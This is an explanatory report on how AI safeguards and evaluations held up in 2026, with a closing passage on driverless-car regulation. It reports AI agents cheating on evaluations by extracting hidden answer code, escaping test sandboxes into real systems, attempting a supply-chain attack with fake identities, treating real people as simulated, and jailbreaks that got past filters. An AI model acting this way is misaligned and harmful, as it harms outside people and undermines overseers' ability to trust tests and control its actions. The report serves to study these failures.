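For the top row, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and judged whether it came from a test. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

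GPT-5.2 identified almost every test for scheming when asked, so near-perfect recognition is possible, at least for a newer model than o3. Yet it mentioned being in a test in only about a quarter of them. In the others, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed without writing it down. The absence of such remarks therefore does not show that the model believed the situation was real.

Replay largely removes this difference between testing and use, but its forecasts are still rough. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases, the predicted and actual rates were usually within a factor of two to five of each other, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others, so even a forecast of no change could score well. When a rate changed by at least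 half, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time, which is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Replay also misses several kinds of failure:

- Like any limited sample, the old conversations may contain no example of a very rare failure.
- Old conversations contain no requests for tools that didn't yet exist, so they may not expose problems that a new tool creates.
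- The main study left out business customers, outside software that uses the model, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.
- The method covers only one reply. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic made a related criticism in November 2026, arguing that tests should examine how a model responds as a conversation develops. In preliminary experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns.

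Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent private data. An outsider could therefore catch a large increase in misbehaviour but could easily miss a small one.

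### When the model cheats

A model's test score can mislead if the model gets the right result by breaking the rules, even if it behaves the same way in real use. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

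METR then had to decide how to count these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

A hypothetical example shows how one set of runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the five are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the way cheating is counted determines whether these tasks are longer or shorter than the model's horizon. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, which is partly why the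 middle interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The problem also affects other models and evaluators. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

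Cheating matters for safeguards because developers often use a model's measured capabilities to decide how much protection it needs. They may underestimate a model that could have solved the tasks honestly if they count cheating as failure, or credit it with abilities it lacks if they count cheating as success. Publishing all three figures, as METR did, at least shows readers how much the estimate depends on how cheating is counted.

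Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI's monitoring caught internal incidents, which OpenAI reported to METR. METR took this as a hopeful sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour. The inference seems rather weak, since open cheating is easier to catch than behaviour a model tries to hide. METR itself says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which is one argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

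### The containment failures of 2026

Isolation is itself a safeguard, and several incidents in 2026 tested it. In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated internal test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an SC Media opinion column, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, which also reached four accounts on four other services. The sandbox had an unknown weakness, so checking its settings against the plan would not have prevented the escape.

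Anthropic's failures had a simpler cause. An outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through this connection. In one case, a model published malicious software that real computers downloaded and ran. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

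OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test run by Irregular, a security company. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did. The made-up name of its target happened to belong to a real website, and the model attacked that site. Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to one fault in one test scenario, so the disclosures are weaker evidence of widespread failure than their number suggests. Irregular corrected the fault, notified those affected and described further work on checking its test environments.

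Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This rate probably understates the chance that an agent will attack a real system when its sandbox is open, because most of those runs presumably had no such opening. A better estimate would count only the runs with the faulty connection, which requires a record of every run's settings. The SC Media column recommends keeping such records so that an evaluator who discovers a fault months later can tell customers which results it affects.

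### AISI's runs with live internet access

AISI's incident was different because the internet connection was deliberate. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

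The most serious case was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted such code to a public project and used fake identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases people's vigilance had prevented it, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

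Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none. The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is larger than chance would usually produce if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

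These runs are poor evidence about whether isolation works, because AISI had chosen not to isolate the agents from the internet. The barrier around AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break through it. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing classifiers. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved.

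The instructions may also have contributed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI had also written some task prompts incorrectly, which made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs had everything they needed and still went outside the task.

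AISI's general security monitoring flagged the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for these tests might have stopped the agents sooner, so the delay is better evidence of how well AISI's existing monitoring worked than of how well monitoring can work.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It also tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs, and revised how it designs tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had resumed most testing. It now aims for the environment to prevent harm however the model behaves.

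Sandbox setup mistakes have continued, though with less serious results. In December 2026, AISI published tests on a new cyber range with the internet switched off. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to the practice network than AISI had intended. Between them, the two Astra models completed all 23 uninterrupted runs. The error put nobody outside the sandbox at risk, but it made the results less informative about whether the models could have broken into the network without that access.

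### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation to examine whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought everything was part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

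The researchers then added clear statements that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The model sometimes wrongly concluded that people were simulated, but never gave a faulty argument that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model carry on with its task.

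In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the incident from a particular point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is useful for comparing models, but it greatly overstates how often Mythos 5 would attack in general, because every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

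If a model suspects that a test is a simulation, its good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, since it might behave worse when it believes the situation is real. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence of a failure, because the model could mistake real people for simulated ones and do the same thing in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

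An improvement is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these analyses. The newer models may have been trained better or may be better at recognizing tests. OpenAI and Apollo tried to separate the same two possibilities a year earlier.

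### What the Astra simulation shows about the product

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would make similar unsanctioned attacks. AISI used Petri to simulate the entire environment, so that no action could affect anyone (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). It again switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt when nothing blocked it.

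Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval.

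The test is good evidence that Astra, without its classifiers, can behave this way in the simulated situation. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, but it reported no comparison with the classifiers on, so the test doesn't measure how well the released product is protected. Astra's attack rate would fall from 29.2% to about 0.3% if the classifiers blocked 99% of the attacks, but only to 14.6% if they blocked half. AISI modelled its scenarios on past incidents, but the frequency of attacks in real use also depends on how often users give the model tasks that could lead it to attack. AISI considers the main limitation to be simulation awareness, which is the model's recognition that it is in a simulation.

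OpenAI's own simulation produced the opposite ranking of the two models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that across 54,218 simulated tasks of the kind OpenAI's staff do, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. That difference is too large to be chance if the tasks are independent. Both rankings may well be correct, since Astra could be safer in routine work and more dangerous in a hacking challenge. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

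Astra's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulation was about 0.06%, several hundred times lower than its rate of completed attacks in AISI's. The two rates measure different things, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of task matters far more here than the choice between Astra and Sol. To learn how well the released product is protected, evaluators would need to run both sets of tasks with its classifiers on and off.

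## What did the limited releases of 2026 show?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each initially withheld at least one new model from the general public. Anthropic and OpenAI were mainly worried about hacking, since a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Claude Fable 5 was released directly to the public but was offline for about 18 days after the US government intervened.

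| Model | Who had access | Who decided | Length | Published evidence on safeguards | Safeguard changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic | Two months before a public counterpart | None known from partners' use | None attributed to this stage |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic, then the US government | 3 days online, about 18 offline | Test of a fix for one bypass | Yes |
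| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 organisations | OpenAI and the US government | 13 days | Red-team results, none from partners' use | Yes, after red-team findings |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited group first, with the strongest cyber functions held back for longer | OpenAI | From September | Tests from before release | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not the general public | Google | From 30 September | None known from this stage | Not known |

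The selected customers' use of these models produced almost no public evidence about safeguards. Most of that evidence came from people who attacked them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations. The partners agreed to use the model for defence, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, once each met Anthropic's security requirements.

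Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. This suggests the model was useful to defenders, although Anthropic didn't say how many of the flaws an older model would have found. The result provides no evidence about filters or refusals, because the partners were trying to repair software and had little reason to attack the model's safeguards.

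The main safeguard at this stage was the list of approved organisations. Testing it would mean checking whether anyone else gained access or whether an approved user misused the model. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) cited a leak involving Mythos as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's security was adequate for such a model. Anthropic's June announcement contains no results on unauthorised access or on misuse by approved users.

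The announcement also says that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The company had doubled its safeguards staff during the previous month, and it set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, so it probably released the model this soon by accepting less precision. It is not publicly known whether anything the Glasswing partners did influenced that decision.

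### Claude Fable 5 and the bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave a small number of Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS reports that AISI broke Fable's safeguards within hours or days. Both accounts can be true if AISI found only narrower jailbreaks.

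Anthropic first changed a safeguard within two days of the launch. The safeguard was aimed at *distillation*, which means training another model on a large model's answers, rather than at hacking. When the system detected signs of distillation, it changed its answers without telling the user. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and that Anthropic apologised. Anthropic now sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The visible version may be easier to probe, but outside testers no longer have to wonder whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or a hidden safeguard. Public use was a good way to discover this problem because it depended on how people outside Anthropic would react.

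On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic linked the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

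On 12 June, Anthropic described the bypass as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, and said that a demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much they mattered. Anthropic sets its filters to block dangerous requests plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. If a jailbreak gets a harmless request through, the filter has failed, but nobody is necessarily closer to a cyberattack. Anthropic classified every Fable jailbreak reported by then as minor in this sense. That classification depends on where the company draws the line between the margin and real danger, which is a good reason for an outsider to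 check it.

To support its view, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit. This comparison is useful because the bypass added little danger in these cases if anyone could get the same help from a model already on sale. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a method tried only on easy flaws may also work on harder ones. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but didn't describe any tests of it on harder targets.

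#### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own measurement, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. For customers who write software all day, that increase may matter more than the block rate.

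Anthropic also didn't publish the number of trials. By the rule of three, its claim would need about 300 attempts without a miss. Even if the true rate were 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice someone who kept trying.

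The larger weakness is that the 99% covers only one known technique. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the safeguards they studied by adapting their attacks, and a filter trained on Amazon's method could be much weaker against a variation of it. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Comparing the two could have shown how much the fix helped against other attacks, but the public has only Anthropic's statement that CAISI agreed both were "extraordinarily strong".

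The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also opened a programme for people to report cyber jailbreaks, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Like CNAS's proposal, the draft scale covers how widely a jailbreak works and how easily other people can obtain it. It also covers how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools and how much effort it takes to turn into an attack. Amazon's bypass would score low for added capability if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

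#### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same model as both Fable and Mythos, which gives it an unusual chance to measure what the safeguards do. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards therefore appear to reduce performance very little on this kind of work.

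For cybersecurity, the same table gives only the Mythos scores, 76.3% on one test and 89.6% on another. It shows how much the safeguards hinder scientists but not how much hacking they prevent. Measuring that would require Fable's scores as well as a test in which people actively try to get round the safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI began a preview of its three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, two weeks after Fable went offline. Sol was the most capable. The Trump administration had asked for a limited start, and NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg report that 20 partners would have access. The government approved the partners one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad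 release.

#### What could 20 partners detect in 13 days?

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. The preview was much better suited to answering the second question, because approved partners are unlikely to attempt serious misuse.

OpenAI didn't publish how much the partners used the models. If each made 1,000 requests a day, they would have made 260,000 in total. If the filters wrongly blocked 1% of those, there would be about 2,600 wrongful blocks to study. OpenAI could also have compared two versions of a filter by assigning requests to them at random. About 35,000 independent requests per version would be enough to detect a fall in wrongful blocks from 1% to 0.8%, by the formula for comparing two proportions.

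The preview would have been much worse at finding problems that depend on the type of customer. If a filter disrupted the work of one organisation in 20, a random group of 20 would include none of them 36% of the time. For a problem affecting one in 100, that chance rises to 82%. A million requests from the same 20 partners would not help much. The government and OpenAI also didn't choose the partners at random, so entire industries may have been missing.

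OpenAI published a system card at each end of the preview, which makes it possible to check what changed:

| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming, in GPU-hours | over 700,000 | over 700,000 |
| Success of the best automated jailbreak after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful cyber examples caught by monitoring | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Harmful biology examples caught by monitoring | 94.8% | 94.8% |

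Monitoring seems to have been about as good at the end as at the beginning. For cyber prompts alone, the share caught rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, but for the models' answers it fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. The monitoring figures come from deliberately difficult examples, so they don't mean that a fifth of all cyber misuse gets through.

The July card also mentions that users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI may have added this because partners complained, but it doesn't say so. Its account of the safeguards doesn't give the number of wrongful blocks during the preview or compare how often they happened before and after a change.

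#### 700,000 GPU-hours and a few hours of expert work

The evidence about resistance to attack came from elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would finish it in about three days. The number measures effort, so it can't show by itself how strong the safeguards are.

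OpenAI tried its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking off, the model Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker at first completed 10.0% of the tasks. This fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

The fall from 83% to 10% is good evidence that the original safeguards stopped most uses of this attack. The later fall to zero is less impressive, since OpenAI had already seen the attack and was trying to block it. Both results appear in the June card, so neither improvement came from the partners' use during the preview.

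Human testers found more. Four private organisations tested for over a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company addressed all their findings before the public launch. AISI also tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made changes in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, and some worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits.

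Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could see how the safeguards had classified each attempt, the exact wording of the rules, and the reasoning of the model that enforced them, so its times don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need. But its repeated success is strong evidence that fixing the reported jailbreaks had not fixed the underlying weakness. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks by launch, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

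OpenAI's broadest claim about the safeguards is that they block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. The increase could come from stopping much more misuse, from stopping more legitimate security work, or from Sol attracting more people who want to hack. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to run the old and new filters on the same requests and have experts check what each one blocked.

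The results for biology also depend on what OpenAI counts as the safeguard. When OpenAI tested Sol without filters, the model scored 94.3% for avoiding unsafe answers to the most severe requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. It scored 98.9% for not refusing harmless requests, up from 91.7%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside assessment, found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk requests, using both safety training and filters. SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had described as representative of the one it planned to launch, so these figures are a reason to test the finished product again.

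### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group in September and held back its strongest cyber functions for longer. Holding a function back can be a very effective safeguard against misuse by people who don't have access to it, but it doesn't test the filters on the rest of the product. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks didn't test those filters either, because AISI ran them with the cyber classifiers off. To test the restriction itself, evaluators would try to obtain the held-back functions with a false identity or a stolen account.

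Google took a similar approach on 30 September, when it decided to withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This limits how many people can misuse Argon, but the decision alone gives no evidence about how well its safeguards would work in public.

Some restrictions that began as stages now look more like permanent tiers. Anthropic still offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, through separate programmes for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's comparison table also lists a "GPT-6 Cyber" separately from Astra, which suggests that OpenAI divides its products similarly. Permanent tiers may be a sensible way to protect the public. Unlike a staged release, though, they don't include a decision about whether to expand access, so developers have less reason to collect evidence for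 one.

### Why the releases are hard to compare

Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic changed the model, added much stricter filters and extended access from a list of approved organisations to the general public. Comparing misuse during the limited stage with misuse after the public launch would therefore have mixed the effects of these changes.

For example, suppose one in a million requests from approved partners is an attempt at misuse, and a weak filter stops half of these attempts. After the public launch, 100 in a million requests are attempts at misuse, and a strong filter stops 99% of them. Successful misuse rises from 0.5 to 1 per million requests, so someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that the safeguards had got worse, even though the second filter is far better.

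Different models can also share a name. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update dated 6 August, OpenAI introduced a new version of Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. A count of August incidents involving "GPT-5.6 Sol" would combine two models used for different kinds of work.

The number of reported jailbreaks depends on how many people are attacking the filter as well as how strong it is. After Fable returned, Anthropic invited people to submit cyber jailbreaks, and the suspension had given the model a lot of publicity. There could therefore be more reports in July than in June even if the filter had become stronger.

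The companies hold data that could settle some of these questions. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and OpenAI reviews accounts that its monitors flag. In their accounts of these releases, neither company reports how many serious attempts it detected, how many succeeded or how long repairs took. With those numbers, broken down by model version and type of user, outsiders could at least compare Fable's old and new filters over similar periods.

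### Should the government decide who goes first?

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the national security risks of advanced AI. It gave the administration and developers 60 days to agree on a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their planned release. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the framework was still unfinished when OpenAI began its preview. Fable's suspension was instead based on export controls, which Anthropic had to follow.

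OpenAI accepted the limited preview but argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer networks. In OpenAI's tests, Sol appeared to be better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, delaying its release would hurt defenders more than attackers.

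Glasswing gives a rough idea of how much defenders lose by waiting. Its first partners found 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or 1,250 a week. If a similar group had to wait two weeks for such a model, it might find 2,500 flaws later than it otherwise would have. The real loss would be smaller, because the group could use an older model in the meantime. Anthropic also says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them, so finding flaws two weeks earlier might not get them fixed any sooner. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, which supports OpenAI's point that a short list of approved customers leaves out most defenders.

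Officials had become more concerned after Anthropic warned that Mythos could find software flaws that hackers might use against critical networks. A review before release lets reviewers look for serious weaknesses while only a few people can exploit them. It can also make the public less reliant on the developer's word. Transformer made this argument in April, after AISI had been unable to check OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5, and said that no developer should make the final decision alone.

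Anthropic partly agrees. It objected to the order against Fable but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It has since promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with help from its technical staff.

Testing before release seems to me better justified than approving customers one by one. Government testers can attack a safeguard without deciding which businesses may use the model, and the order concerns early access for the government. Limiting access to 20 chosen customers reduces exposure for a few weeks, but it produces little evidence about what will happen when the model is released to everyone else.

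The government's two decisions that summer also look hard to reconcile. It acted against Fable after a report of what Anthropic considered a narrow bypass, then approved the public release of Sol although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as secret evidence about Fable or confidence in OpenAI's repairs. But the government didn't publish a threshold with either decision, so a developer preparing its next release couldn't tell from these decisions how serious a jailbreak has to be to block that release.

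## What have regulator-supervised trials shown?

In most of the limited releases of 2026, developers chose the stages and published little about what happened in them. A regulator can require developers to follow set stages and report what happens in each. Driverless taxis in the United States have gone through this kind of process, and researchers can measure the results in crashes and injuries.

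### Permits and crash reports

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver who can take over, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Under the rules approved in April 2026, it must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase (500,000 for heavy vehicles) and write a safety case. It must also report its mileage, collisions, system failures and hard braking. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed without shutting it down. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

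The mileage requirement is too small to show that a car is safe. In four cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. At that rate, human drivers would have about 0.2 crashes per 50,000 miles on average. A car that crashed three times as often would still have a 54% chance of finishing a phase without a crash. The requirement can expose a car that barely works, but to detect smaller safety problems the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on reports from later stages.

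The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies nationwide to report a serious crash within five days if their driverless system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly, generally when the damage exceeds $1,000. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

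The federal order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counts 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars that were serious enough for a police report. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo had volunteered its driverless mileage.

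### How many miles would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To show that driverless cars have a 20% lower death rate, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

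A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that this calculation considers only a car's mileage. He argues that nobody would build such a car without precautions that give some confidence in it beforehand, so the question should be how much confidence the driving adds. But he agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much there was before.

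The required distance is much shorter for more common harms and larger improvements. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If driverless cars prevented 80% of those crashes, fewer than 2 million miles would usually be enough to show an improvement over human drivers. An 80% reduction in deaths would take about 590 million miles to show (both figures assume 95% confidence and 80% power). Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and acknowledges that this isn't yet enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. It drove most of those miles after regulators had let it carry passengers, so the evidence didn't exist when they made their first decisions.

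### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's own researchers. It covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its federal reports and calculated the human crash rate from police records and official mileage for the same places, vehicle types and kinds of road.

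Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, caused a suspected serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87–99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less common (76–98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo. Waymo put the reduction in all injury crashes at 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

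Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. These results haven't gone through peer review. The crash counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

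With only three serious crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

For the first row, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 696 crashes and the reduction would be 74%, which is somewhat smaller but supports the same conclusion. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting.

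Outsiders can check much of this analysis. Waymo publishes its mileage by location, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind the benchmark, so anyone can repeat the calculation with different assumptions. They can't check the mileage itself in the same way, because it comes from the company.

#### An outside analysis

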